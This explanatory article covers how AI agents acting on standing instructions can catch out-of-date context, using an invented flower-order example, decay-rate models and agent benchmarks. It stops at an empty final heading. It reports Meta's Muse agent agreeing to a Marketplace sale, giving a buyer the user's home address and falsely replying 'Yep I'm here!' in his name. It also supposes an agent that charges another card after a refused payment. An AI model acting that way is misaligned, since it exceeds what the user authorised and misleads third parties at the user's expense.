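# How AI agents can detect out-of-date context before a routine action does harm

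## What stale context is and how it turns a routine action into a harmful one

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to do things for a person, such as answering email, booking a table or paying a bill. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) explains that an agent uses the same model as a chatbot but runs it in a loop, so it can take steps while the user isn't looking. Meta released Muse, an agent for the general public, in September 2026, and OpenAI has rolled out its own "always on" helpers, called dots.

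Agents are appealing largely because a user can give an order once and the agent keeps carrying it out. But the order rests on facts about people, accounts and plans that can stop being true while the order is still in effect. An agent's *context* is everything it relies on when it acts: the conversation, stored memories, earlier results from other programs, and the user's instructions. *Stale context* is context that was true when it was recorded but no longer matches the world. Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Rivera was concerned about which keys people hand over, while the problem with stale context is that the to-do list is out of date.

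### How context feeds the next action

A language model receives text and produces text, and has no other access to the world. Ordinary software assembles a long text, passes it to the model, and checks the model's output for a requested action. The software then carries out that action through a *tool*, a connection to another program such as a florist's ordering page or a bank's payment system. It adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the task is finished.

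The current conversation goes into that text more or less whole. There are usually too many stored memories, which are notes from earlier sessions, to include them all, so the software searches for the ones that resemble the present request. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can tell that their memories are out of date, points out that such a search favours notes that resemble the request over notes that are current. A request for a commuting plan may bring up an old note that the user cycles to work, even though the user has since reported a broken leg. Tool results can also go out of date. A bank balance that the agent read on Tuesday may be wrong by Friday, even if it still looks official.

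All this can cover much of a person's life. The reporter Katie Paul lists email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home among the kinds of app that Meta designed Muse to reach, with the user choosing which to connect. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told reporters, in an account carried by Sataua, that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, even after the user withdraws its access. Bagheri was talking about privacy, but this also affects accuracy, because the agent can keep its old copy after losing the connection it could have used to correct it.

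It helps to distinguish an agent's copy of a fact from the *source of record*, which holds the current value. The bank's own system is the source of record for whether an account is open, and the user is the source of record for what they want.

A *routine action* is one that the agent takes repeatedly or by default, without a new decision by the user. Often it comes from a *standing instruction*, a request to do something repeatedly or at a later date. An *assumption* is a fact that must hold for the action to be right. Users seldom state their assumptions when they give an instruction, because the assumptions are too obvious to mention at the time. Product design can then make these assumptions even harder to notice. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets previously authorised, lower-risk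 tasks go ahead. This is sensible, but it means that nobody reviews the tasks a user approved long ago.

### Maya's flowers

In an invented example, Maya has told her assistant to send flowers to her aunt Ruth every 14 May, Ruth's birthday, and to pay from an account that Maya shares with her partner. The first year goes well. On the next 14 May, a timer starts the agent, the software loads the instruction, and a memory search finds Ruth's address and the account details. The agent places the order, the florist's system confirms it, and Maya gets a message that the flowers are on their way. The agent could complete all of these steps whether or not Ruth was still alive.

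Suppose Ruth died in March. The order goes through as before. A bouquet with a birthday card arrives at the house where her husband now lives alone, and Maya reads a cheerful notice about her aunt's present. The order depended on Ruth being alive, a condition Maya would have found it absurd to write down.

Suppose instead that Ruth is in good health, but Maya and her partner broke up in February. The address is right, Ruth would love the flowers, and the bank approves the payment because Maya's name is still on the account. But her partner no longer agrees to Maya spending shared money on her own relatives. The order passes every technical check, and Maya has to explain the charge in the middle of a separation.

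A job loss is harder to judge. The instruction depended on the price of a bouquet not mattering to Maya, and now it might. She might rather phone Ruth and keep the money for rent, or the flowers might be the last thing she would give up. No database records which she would prefer, so only Maya can tell the agent.

A closed account breaks only the assumption that the payment will work, and the agent finds out when the bank refuses the charge. If the agent stopped there, this would be the mildest of the four events. But an agent built to finish its tasks may try the next card on file and pay for the flowers with money Maya had set aside for something else. An agent that checked only whether the payment method works would catch the closed account but miss the death, the breakup and the job loss.

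### Three ways context goes stale

Context sometimes goes stale just because time passes. If Maya mentions that Ruth is staying with a friend this week, the friend's address will be wrong for Ruth by the following week, even without any new event or news. Last year's price for a bouquet goes out of date in the same way. An agent needs little more than the note's date and today's date to doubt such information.

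In other cases, later evidence implies a change. Suppose Maya asks the same assistant in March to help write a eulogy for her mother's sister and doesn't mention flowers. The agent now has good reason to doubt the May order, but it can't be certain, because Maya may have two aunts. In the broken-leg example from *STALE*, the user never takes back the remark about cycling to work, and only asks, months later, how to recover from the injury. Chao and colleagues treat each message as partial and noisy evidence about the user's state, which the assistant cannot observe directly. Drawing the right conclusion from such evidence is hard, and the best model in their tests scored 55.2% overall.

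Context can also go stale when the source of record changes and nothing in the context reflects it. Suppose the bank closes the shared account in April and posts a letter to Maya's old flat. The assistant receives no message suggesting the account has closed and can't infer it from old notes, so it has to read the bank's system again.

The same event can make context stale by more than one of these routes. The eulogy may give the assistant evidence of Ruth's death, or Maya may have arranged everything by phone and left the assistant no record of it. The routes differ in what would reveal the change, which could be a clock, an inference from material the agent already has, or a new check of the source. An agent that is excellent at inference could still try to pay from a closed account every time if it never checks the account's status.

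### A wrong fact is not yet a harmful action

Most stale facts do no harm. The assistant's notes might record that Ruth drives a green Fiat and has a cat named Biscuit. If Ruth has sold the car and the cat has died, both notes are wrong, but the flowers still arrive. A stale fact does harm only when an action depends on it and someone loses something because it is wrong. If Maya asks for a warmer message on the card next year and the assistant sends love to Biscuit, the note about the cat, which was already wrong, begins to matter.

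The cycling memory also does no harm in storage until the user asks for a commuting plan. Chao and colleagues say that the injury undermines the memory's near-term use. The memory will become accurate again, so an agent that deleted it would be missing correct information a few months later.

An assistant with thousands of notes about a person will always have many that are out of date, and asking about each one would wear the user out. The Meta executives in Axios' report worried that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. An agent should focus on the assumptions that its next action depends on and that would lead to someone being hurt if they were wrong.

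Software can also do harm when none of its information is false. A well-known example predates AI agents. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, a blog post of 24 December 2014, the web designer Eric Meyer described what Facebook had shown him that afternoon. Its "Year in Review" feature gathered a user's photos into a summary of the past twelve months, by default with the caption "It's been a great year! Thanks for being a part of it." Meyer had avoided making a summary, but Facebook put an advertisement for the feature in his feed with the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" and a picture of his daughter Rebecca. She had died that June, on her sixth birthday, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app*. The advertisement kept coming back with new festive backgrounds, and the only way to hide it was through a drop-down menu that Meyer thought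 few people knew about.

The software had not malfunctioned. It picked photos by engagement, not circumstance, as Shalby (2014) explained in *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'*. A photo that draws condolences can therefore score as well as one that draws congratulations. Meyer granted that the picture was accurate, since his year *had* looked like that, and that the code worked in the overwhelming majority of cases. But the designers had assumed that a user would be glad to see their most popular photo. Rebecca's death made that assumption false for Meyer, and the feature did not account for it.

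Meyer proposed two fixes. Facebook should not fill in a picture until it is sure that the user wants to see pictures from the year. It should also ask people whether they want a preview, with a plain yes or no, and let those who decline choose to be asked again later or never. Neither fix depends on detecting grief, which Meyer suspected might not be reliably possible. A reader disagreed in the comments, suggesting that Facebook leave out any photo if at least a tenth of the replies to it contain words like "sorry" or "condolences", and estimated that an intern could build this in a day.

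That filter might well have spared Meyer. It would probably not have helped another reader, whose Year in Review picture showed the reader with a wife of less than a year and a man the couple had met on holiday. She had since left with him, but people don't write condolences under a holiday photo. A third person's review began and ended with photos of their father, who had died that year. The review hurt, but this person chose to publish it to share what had happened. So even with a perfect detector of deaths, Facebook would not have known what to do, whereas Meyer's yes-or-no question works for all three.

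Meyer objected when many people blamed careless programmers. Three days later, in *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (2014), he described the same failure at ThinkUp, a small service that reported on people's use of social networks. ThinkUp had congratulated him on his most popular shared link, which led to Rebecca's obituary, even though he counted its makers among the most caring people he knew. Facebook's product manager apologised, and Meyer spoke with the company's design and content teams the following spring. In *A “Year in Review” Review* (2015), he found that year's edition much more careful but less lively, which he thought was an appropriate trade-off.

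### An assumption that nobody had checked

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that Muse agreed by itself to sell a computer keyboard, arranged a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address.

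In *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) reconstructs the evening from Muse's message to Robb, which Robb posted as a screenshot. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't available, and he says he didn't yet know anyone was coming. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name and offered to try again another day.

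Muse appears to have acted on an unchecked assumption, although the case resembles stale context. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any fact had changed, and Muse does not appear to have held a note that Robb was at home that was true at six o'clock but false by nine. It sent a statement about the present without any evidence for it. This difference determines which remedies could help. Dating memories or deleting old ones would not have changed the 9:27 message, but asking Robb would have prevented it.

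What Robb had authorised is still disputed. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that in similar reports Meta had looked into before, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had already turned up. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, considered it unclear whether the agent had overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. The dispute hardly matters for the 9:27 message, because permission to sell a keyboard, however broad, contains no information about where the seller is that evening.

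## Listing what a routine action assumes and how long each assumption lasts

Before agreeing to a pickup that evening, Muse needed to know whether Robb would be at home, and nobody had told it. An agent can find gaps like this by writing out what an action assumes before taking it. One method is to go through each part of the instruction (who receives something, where it goes, who pays, why the user wanted it) and ask what could have happened since to make the user regret the action. The reason is the easiest part to skip because the instruction may not state it. Maya's instruction gives a name and a date, but the assumption that Ruth is alive comes from the reason behind it, which is that Ruth will enjoy having flowers on her birthday.

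For Maya's order, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | What would break it | Source of record | Harm if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is alive | Her death | Ruth's family, usually through Maya | Her widower receives a birthday card for her |
| Ruth lives at the stored address | A move | Ruth | A stranger gets the flowers |
| Maya's partner agrees to the spending | A breakup | Maya and her partner | Maya has to explain the charge during a separation |
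| Maya can spare the money | Job loss | Maya | Rent money goes on a bouquet |
| The shared account is open | The bank or an account holder closes it | The bank's system | The payment fails, or the agent charges another card |
| Maya still wants to send flowers | A quarrel or a change of mind | Maya | Ruth gets a present that Maya didn't mean to send |

Software can query only one of these sources, the bank's system. For nearly everything else the agent has to ask Maya.

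### Why the list never ends

The table lists six assumptions, but it could easily list sixty. For example, Ruth may have developed hay fever, or the florist may have changed hands and started sending wilted stock. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) had the same difficulty listing every assumption when they tried to describe a program that could prove, from written facts, that a plan would work.

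Their plan was to look up a phone number, dial it and talk. To prove that the plan would work, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. People wouldn't normally mention this, but the proof fails without it. In general, each action may need a separate statement for each fact it leaves unchanged, so *n* actions and *m* changeable facts may require *m* × *n* statements. An assistant with 50 possible actions and 2,000 notes could need 100,000 statements, nearly all of them to record that an action leaves a note unchanged. The problem of representing what stays the same without listing it all is called the *frame problem*.

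McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing only the facts that an action changes and assuming the rest stay the same. An agent's memory usually works this way too, since the agent treats a note as true until something overwrites it.

The phone call also illustrates what researchers later named the *qualification problem*. Dialling leads to a conversation only if nothing prevents it. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that might, including a torn-out page, an inked-out number and the sudden incapacity of the person at the other end, and noted that they could extend the list indefinitely. They tentatively proposed letting the program conclude that a call *normally* succeeds, and so probably will, unless its stored facts include a reason to think otherwise. They also warned that the idea might prove useless.

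Maya's agent would then conclude every May that flowers will probably please Ruth, until somebody records that she has died. Some default of this kind is unavoidable, because no agent can check an endless list.

### When changes happen out of sight

Presuming that facts persist works well in chess, where the program sees every move that changes the board, but not when things change unobserved. *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) gives the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can be fairly sure that the newspaper will be gone by the next ride, but has no idea who will take it or when. A program that presumes persistence would still predict that the newspaper is on the seat, because it has no record of a particular event that removed it. An agent that has received no news of Ruth's death makes the same mistake when it assumes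 she is still alive.

Dean and Kanazawa replaced the default with a probability that falls over time. They gave each kind of fact a *survivor function*, the chance that the fact still holds a given time after it was known to hold. Their example was a robot foreman deciding which truck to load next. If the chance that a truck is still waiting at the dock drops by 5% every 15 minutes, it is 0.95^4, or about 0.81, after an hour.

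McCarthy and Hayes had objected to attaching probabilities to everything because the information needed to assign them is not ordinarily available. Dean and Kanazawa replied in *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning* (1988) that statistics on how long things last are easy to obtain. This is true in a warehouse, where the robot can record how long each truck waited before its driver gave up. After *n* trucks, it has a curve that drops by 1/*n* at each of those times. Maya's assistant can't collect repeated observations of Ruth's death, so it has to use death rates from other people.

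### Working out the chance that nothing has changed

Suppose a fact has the same chance *q* of failing in any given year. It survives the first year with probability 1 − *q*. To last two years it must survive both, with probability (1 − *q*) × (1 − *q*), and after *t* years the chance that it still holds is

(1 − *q*)^*t*

The yearly rates below are only illustrative: 2% for Ruth's death, 5% for a breakup and 10% for Maya losing her job.

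| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is alive | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Maya and her partner are together | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Maya has kept her job | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| All three, if they are independent | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The bottom row is the product of the three rows above it, so the one-year figure is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.84. Each assumption looks reasonable by itself, but there is a 16% chance that at least one has failed within a year. After four years, that chance is slightly over 50%.

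Official statistics can help show whether the rates are reasonable. A US Treasury regulation on pensions, in the copy on CustomsMobile, gives a yearly death rate of 1.4% for a male pensioner aged 68 in 2024, rising to 1.6% at 70 in 2026. A rate of 2% would therefore fit a man a few years older, and probably a woman older still, but it would be far too high for a young aunt. Maleh, Yaw and Bosley (2026), in *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers*, put the chance that a 20-year-old American worker dies before normal retirement age at 13%, or about 0.3% a year on average. An agent that knows Ruth's age can replace a single guess with the figure for her age and sex in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*.

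The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 62.8 million job separations in the United States in 2025, including 38.0 million quits. Layoffs and discharges came to 21.2 million, according to investingLive, a financial news site. That is roughly 13 for every 100 jobs, but not a 13% chance of layoff for each worker, because someone who lost three short-term jobs is counted three times. For a person settled in a job, 10% is probably too high. Divorce statistics would be less useful for checking the 5%, since Maya and her partner may never have married.

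The multiplication is also valid only if the assumptions fail independently. Dean and Kanazawa made the same simplification, and it is often wrong. Suppose the shared account closes in 60% of the years when a couple breaks up and in 1% of other years. With a 5% chance of a breakup each year, the account closes in about 4% of years overall. If the two events were independent, they would happen in the same year with probability 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%. The true figure is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, fifteen times as high.

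This makes the order a little safer than the multiplication suggests, because failures that cluster in the same years leave more years without any. But in this example, about three in four closures come with a breakup, so an agent that treats the refusal as a payment glitch and tries another card will usually do so during a separation. Dean and Kanazawa also warned against counting the same effect twice. A closure rate taken from all joint accounts already includes closures after breakups, so adding a rule that breakups close accounts would count them again.

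A constant rate is also a simplification, since Ruth's chance of dying, for example, rises with age. Dean and Kanazawa noted that many conditions hold reliably for a while and then fail quickly around a typical duration, whereas a constant rate makes the probability fall fastest at the start. They added an initial delay during which the probability doesn't fall at all. The Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/η)^κ), is more flexible, with η setting the timescale and κ the shape. The rate is constant when κ is 1 and rises over time when κ is above 1.

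*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the Weibull curve for agent memories, but measures time from when the agent last successfully retrieved the memory. That may be a fair way to judge which notes are useful, but it is a bad way to judge which are true, because Ruth can move even if the agent looks up her address every May.

### One expiry date, or a rate for each kind of fact

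The simplest implementation gives every stored fact the same lifespan. In *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days by default. After a year, the agent's confidence that Ruth is alive would fall to about 0.02%, which is far too low, while a bank balance from three days ago would keep 93% of its original confidence, which is far too high. The design is good in one respect, because the software applies the discount only when it reads a fact and leaves the stored record unchanged.

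In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested how a memory system performs when all its memories share one lifespan. They generated 909 fictional user histories, each covering roughly two to four years, and trained the system to give the current answer while a fact held and "unknown" after it expired. On users held back for testing, the system scored 0.60 when lifespans could differ between memories and 0.48 when all memories shared one. With the shared lifespan, it correctly answered "unknown" for only 9% of expired short-lived facts, such as what the user had for lunch.

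Grouping facts by kind helps somewhat in judging how long each will last. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, sorted personal facts into eleven kinds, with half-lives from 19 days for identity and relationships down to 4 days for logistics such as flight times. One version of their system passed 73% of 516 test questions with separate decay rates and 66% without them. The sorting doesn't have to be very fine. On a benchmark built by other researchers, the system answered 118 of 280 questions correctly with one category, 133 with seven and 131 with eleven.

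The software uses these half-lives to choose which notes to retrieve, and an agent shouldn't read them as the probability that a fact is still true. Read that way, a 19-day half-life would mean that Maya and her partner had about a two-in-a-million chance of still being together after a year.

*Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence than it appears to for making different kinds of memory decay at different rates. Its system was inspired by scrub jays, which go back for buried worms while they are fresh and for peanuts once the worms have rotted. The system got 37.1% of answers right, against 37.5% for a simpler one with a single decay rate. The researchers base their case on a different measure, how well a system copes with time gaps it wasn't tuned for. But their formula, as printed, gives a higher score when accuracy on the unfamiliar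 gap drops, which is the reverse of how the researchers interpret it.

Their more useful result is that a language model answering from retrieved memories improved its score from 62.7% to 67.2% when a plain prompt included each memory's age and some guidance on how long different kinds of fact last. So an agent may not need an elaborate decay formula if it can see the dates.

Someone still has to specify how long each kind of fact lasts, but a model can make a first guess. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023), researchers trained a small language model to predict how long a statement would stay true, choosing from thirteen duration classes, from seconds to centuries.

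A fixed expiry date is still the right choice for a fact with a known end, such as Ruth's week at a friend's house. For open-ended facts, a separate rate for each kind of fact is better. In both cases, the agent should check old information rather than delete it. Bhandari and colleagues themselves warn that software which forgets automatically could silently drop medical or financial information that it had misclassified as short-lived.

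### What a population rate tells an agent about one person

One objection is that a rate of 2% describes a population, while Ruth is one person who is either alive or dead. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found some support for this in their fictional users. The content of a fact explained only about a third of the variation in how stable it was (an R² of 0.36), because the same fact could last for years with one user and weeks with another. They designed the users to differ, so the exact figure is weak evidence about real people, but real people surely differ too.

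The user's wording can suggest how long an assumption will last. "I am working at Corvida" hints that the job is temporary, which "I work at Corvida" doesn't. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often lose this hint when they turn a conversation into notes. In 210 of 381 matched pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the plain "works" statement as it was. It never changed only "works" to "is working".

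The loss can affect what an agent does later. When GLM-5.2 read notes that were eight months old, it acted without asking the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. The verb made no difference for several other models, and Kimi K2.6 acted without asking more often on the "is working" notes. Since nobody can be sure which model will read a note, Panthi and colleagues recommend storing the user's words and the date alongside any summary.

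That still leaves many facts for which the agent has only a general rate. The best reply to the objection is that the rate sets how often to check, and the agent doesn't have to believe anything about Ruth in particular. Suppose Maya's agent checks an assumption again once the chance that it has failed reaches 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)^*t* = 0.95 gives

*t* = ln 0.95 / ln(1 − *q*)

With the illustrative rates, the check comes after about two and a half years for Ruth being alive, one year for the relationship and six months for the job. If a rate is wrong, the check comes too early or too late, but the agent doesn't draw a false conclusion about anyone.

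This reply is mostly convincing, although a birthday card can still reach a widower if the check comes late. The same 5% limit for every assumption is also hard to defend when the harms are so unequal. A 1% limit for Ruth's death shortens her interval to about six months, so an agent placing a yearly order would check before every birthday. The right limit depends on how much harm acting on a doubtful assumption could do. If Maya mentions that Ruth has moved to a hospice, the agent should go by that news instead of the general rate.

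Dean and Kanazawa wanted a planner to record its reasons when it commits to a plan, along with when it should reconsider. For Maya's order, that means adding two columns to the table of assumptions, one for when someone last confirmed each assumption and one for when the next check is due. The agent then has to compare those dates with today's, and agents often have the date but don't use it.

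## Noticing that time has passed

When Maya writes to her assistant in March and again in June, the model does not run during the three months in between. The software runs it in March to produce a reply, then again in June with the new message directly below the old one. Das (2026), in *TIME*, points out that unless the text mentions the time, a model cannot distinguish a message sent seconds later from one sent weeks later.

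Models are no better at timing themselves. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to estimate how long each of 68 tasks would take them, and GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long. After some longer jobs, GPT-4o gave estimates that were too short, reporting 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. A model "observes tokens, not elapsed time", tokens being the fragments of text it reads and writes. Software can add the current date to that text, but the model cannot observe how long its own output is taking.

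Agents have similar trouble with deadlines. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared negotiating agents given only the total time available with agents also given the remaining time at every turn. The updates changed the outcomes of the negotiations, which suggests that the agents without them weren't tracking the time.

An agent therefore has to work out from text that time has passed, which a person simply experiences. It needs to get today's date, compare it with the date in its notes, and change its plan if necessary. Timestamps alone don't ensure this. Das wrote 77 short dialogues with a timestamp on each user message. Qwen3-32B, the largest standard model tested, scored 37 out of 100 with reasoning on. It was weak at recognising that a long gap between messages had made earlier assumptions doubtful.

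### An appointment that is already over

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) separated these steps. Each test began with a conversation dated 1 March 2026 about a future event, such as a health check at 9 am on 6 May. The agent's notes contained the booking, preparation instructions, an unrelated invitation, and the user's plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow. The user then came back and asked how to plan the evening, given what the agent already knew.

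The researchers kept the conversation fixed and set a virtual clock to 15 days or one day before the event, or to 30 or 120 days after it. If the event is a health check, the agent should help the user get ready on 5 May, the day before, but advice about fasting is useless by 5 June.

They collected 940 answers from five models, covering up to 19 kinds of event, including visa interviews and thesis defences. They also varied how the model could learn the date. The table counts answers given after the event, except those the automated judge could not label.

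| How the model could learn the date | Answers that still treated the event as upcoming |
|---|---|
| It could call a clock tool | 73 of 124 |
| The user's message included the current date | 32 of 132 |
| The software had already called the clock and supplied the result | 48 of 188 |
| A note gave both dates and stated whether the event had passed | 0 of 189 |
| The user asked for advice as of a named date | 0 of 69 |

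Getting the date was rarely the problem. The four models that showed their reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 answers when the message gave no date, and in only 30 of 168 when it did. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the event and treated the event as upcoming in 25 of 26 answers. The four reasoning models also compared dates easily, each getting at least 69 of 70 questions right on a separate date quiz.

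The models' main failure was not changing the plan. Even after calling the clock, they treated the past event as upcoming in 42 of 92 answers. Su and colleagues also examined 346 answers from the four reasoning models, including some where the date came with the message or the software had called the clock. In 342 of these, the reasoning included the fact that the event date had passed, but in 116 of those 342 the final answer did not take it into account.

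In the health-check example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the clock on 5 June and wrote in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago, but still told the user to write down the appointment time, check the clinic's location and go to bed early. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version given the same conversation and clock reading, dropped the old plan and asked which upcoming event the user meant.

Su and colleagues also compared pairs of answers from the same model about the same event, with the same time gap. Across 118 pairs, putting the date in the message reduced the number of answers that treated the event as upcoming from 71 to 28. Supplying the clock result reduced it from 73 to 32 across 124 pairs, and stating outright that the date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 across 123 pairs.

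They concluded that the main difficulty is working out how the two dates relate. Their own data cast doubt on this, because the models had already worked it out in nearly every reasoning trace. The answers given as of a named date were also free of the error, although nobody had done the comparison for the model. A more likely explanation is that models give more weight to a fact presented as part of the task than to a conclusion reached in their own reasoning.

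The same fix makes sense under both explanations. Ordinary code can compare the recorded date with today's and put the result in the text before the model runs. This takes one line per dated note and doesn't rely on the model to make the comparison.

The mistake was no rarer after four months away than after one. With only a clock tool available, the models treated the event as upcoming in 34 of 55 answers after 30 days and 35 of 55 after 120 days. When the software supplied the clock result, they made the error in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that models interpret "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes relative to the day of the new question. That could explain the error but not the increase, because the notes contain the same words at both intervals.

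### Passed, outcome unknown

Suppose Maya mentioned in March that Ruth was due to have a hip operation on 6 May. An assistant that sends Ruth a good-luck card in June has made the error above. Congratulating her on a successful operation may do more harm, because the assistant knows only that the planned date has passed. The hospital may have postponed the operation, or it may have gone badly.

Su and colleagues call the correct state "passed-unresolved". An agent in this state stops preparing for the event but doesn't assume that it took place. This matters for ordinary bookings too, because if the agent marks a missed health check as done, nobody will book another one.

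The note that eliminated the first error did not prevent this one. When the models were told that the date had passed, 102 of 189 answers contained wording associated with completion. The true number of unfounded assumptions is probably lower, because the word search also caught hedged phrases such as "if you have finished". Still, software that writes "this date has passed" should add "outcome unknown", which is just as easy to write.

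An agent can respect that uncertainty and still be useful, for example by suggesting a quiet evening and asking how the appointment went. The study's grading of such replies looks uneven. The judge rejected six answers because they only asked which event the user meant, even though they had dropped the old plan. But it accepted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's answer about the health check, which ended with much the same question.

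The numbers also call for caution for other reasons. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and every one used the same basic question, which encouraged the model to rely on its old notes. Language models graded the answers. A second automated judge agreed with the first in 366 of 379 judgments about whether the model still treated the event as upcoming. That is reassuring, although two models can make the same mistakes. When the researchers repeated 48 of the tests, only 35 got the same label every time.

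Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of the 116 answers that ignored their own reasoning, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. The models were only giving advice. Su and colleagues did not test an agent with a standing instruction to order flowers, which might do better or worse.

### When to look something up again

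Software can check whether an appointment has passed by comparing its date with today's. But much of what an agent looks up, such as a bank balance or a hotel price, has no expiry date, only the time when the agent read it. The agent then has to judge whether enough time has passed for the information to be worth checking again.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset for comparing this judgement with people's. It covers 76 scenarios, from university degree requirements, which rarely change, to stock prices, which change by the second. The researchers wrote example dialogues for each scenario, had GPT-4o generate more, and kept 1,864 after filtering. Every dialogue ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again.

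Each dialogue has three versions that differ only in the delay before the last question. The delays are longer for subjects that change more slowly. They average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock prices, and three minutes, three days and three months for degree requirements.

At least five people judged whether the agent should answer each version directly or call the tool, and they could give either a firm choice or a leaning. The researchers discarded cases where the average judgement was unclear, leaving 3,016 of 5,592. The test is therefore easier than real life, where an agent also faces cases that people find unclear.

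The score is the average of two percentages: how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, the best scored slightly above 55%, as expected when the text doesn't reveal the delay. With a timestamp on every message, none reached 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, even where people thought another call was pointless.

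The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the delays were similar and whether or not they could see timestamps. The researchers suggest that models may use the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time. That would be a poor guide for Maya's assistant, which may receive twenty messages in an hour and then none for three months.

Reasoning barely helped the Qwen3 models in this test, perhaps because they seldom reasoned about time. At most 16% of any model's reasoning traces contained a general word about time, such as "date" or "hour". The models in Su's study nearly always mentioned that the date had passed, but their task made the date much more prominent.

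Cheng and colleagues also tried stating the delay outright, for example "2 minutes passed". Most models gained nothing and the rest gained at most 1 to 4 percentage points. The short note tested by Su and colleagues removed the error completely because it said that the appointment's date had passed, which was enough for the agent to decide whether to prepare for it. An agent that knows three days have passed must also judge how long a hotel price usually lasts, so it still needs the persistence rates from the previous section.

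A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect either. A longer prompt with examples of when to call a tool again substantially improved the performance of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Training on part of the dataset worked much better.

Nobody appears to have published TicToc scores for newer models, so their performance is unclear. The two DeepSeek versions in Su's study give some reason for optimism. With only a clock tool, the earlier version treated the past event as upcoming in 21 of 25 answers, and the later version did so in none of its 21.

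Agents still struggle with broader timed tasks, though. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks with timing requirements in SimuHome, an environment that keeps changing while the agent works. Claude Code running Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of the tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with each of two models. Another agent, Hermes, sometimes failed to set up the action that was due later.

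### Acting when the time comes

Maya's assistant also has to send the flowers when 14 May arrives, because an agent that avoided outdated actions by never acting would be no use to her. Psychologists call remembering to do something later *prospective memory*.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents carry out 81 tasks at the right moment during a simulated week of 80 steps, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The agent sees the clock and the inbox only if it asks for them. The main score, F1, reaches 100% only if the agent has no misses and no false alarms.

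Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. In the best setup, the agent could choose whether to receive regular reminders to check for changes, and the models averaged 65.1%. The abstract attributes this average to GPT-5.4, which scored 79.1% in that setup. Tasks that the user had changed or rescheduled were harder, and no setup averaged above 47.2% on them. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes worked best for these tasks but caused 489 false alarms across the eight models.

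*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model brings up an earlier remark at the right moment without being asked. For instance, a user mentions putting a cello in a taxi's boot and later says they have arrived. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave 98.2% of the reminders that were due in the basic version of the test. But when something in the conversation had already removed the need for a reminder, it correctly stayed silent only 43.9% of the time. The test had no such cases for reminders tied to a time, so the false-alarm rate for those is unknown.

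GPT-4.1 gave 59% of timed reminders when the user had only mentioned the time constraint, and 81% when the user had also asked for a reminder. Maya's standing instruction has an advantage here because it is an explicit request.

### Dropping a plan that is over

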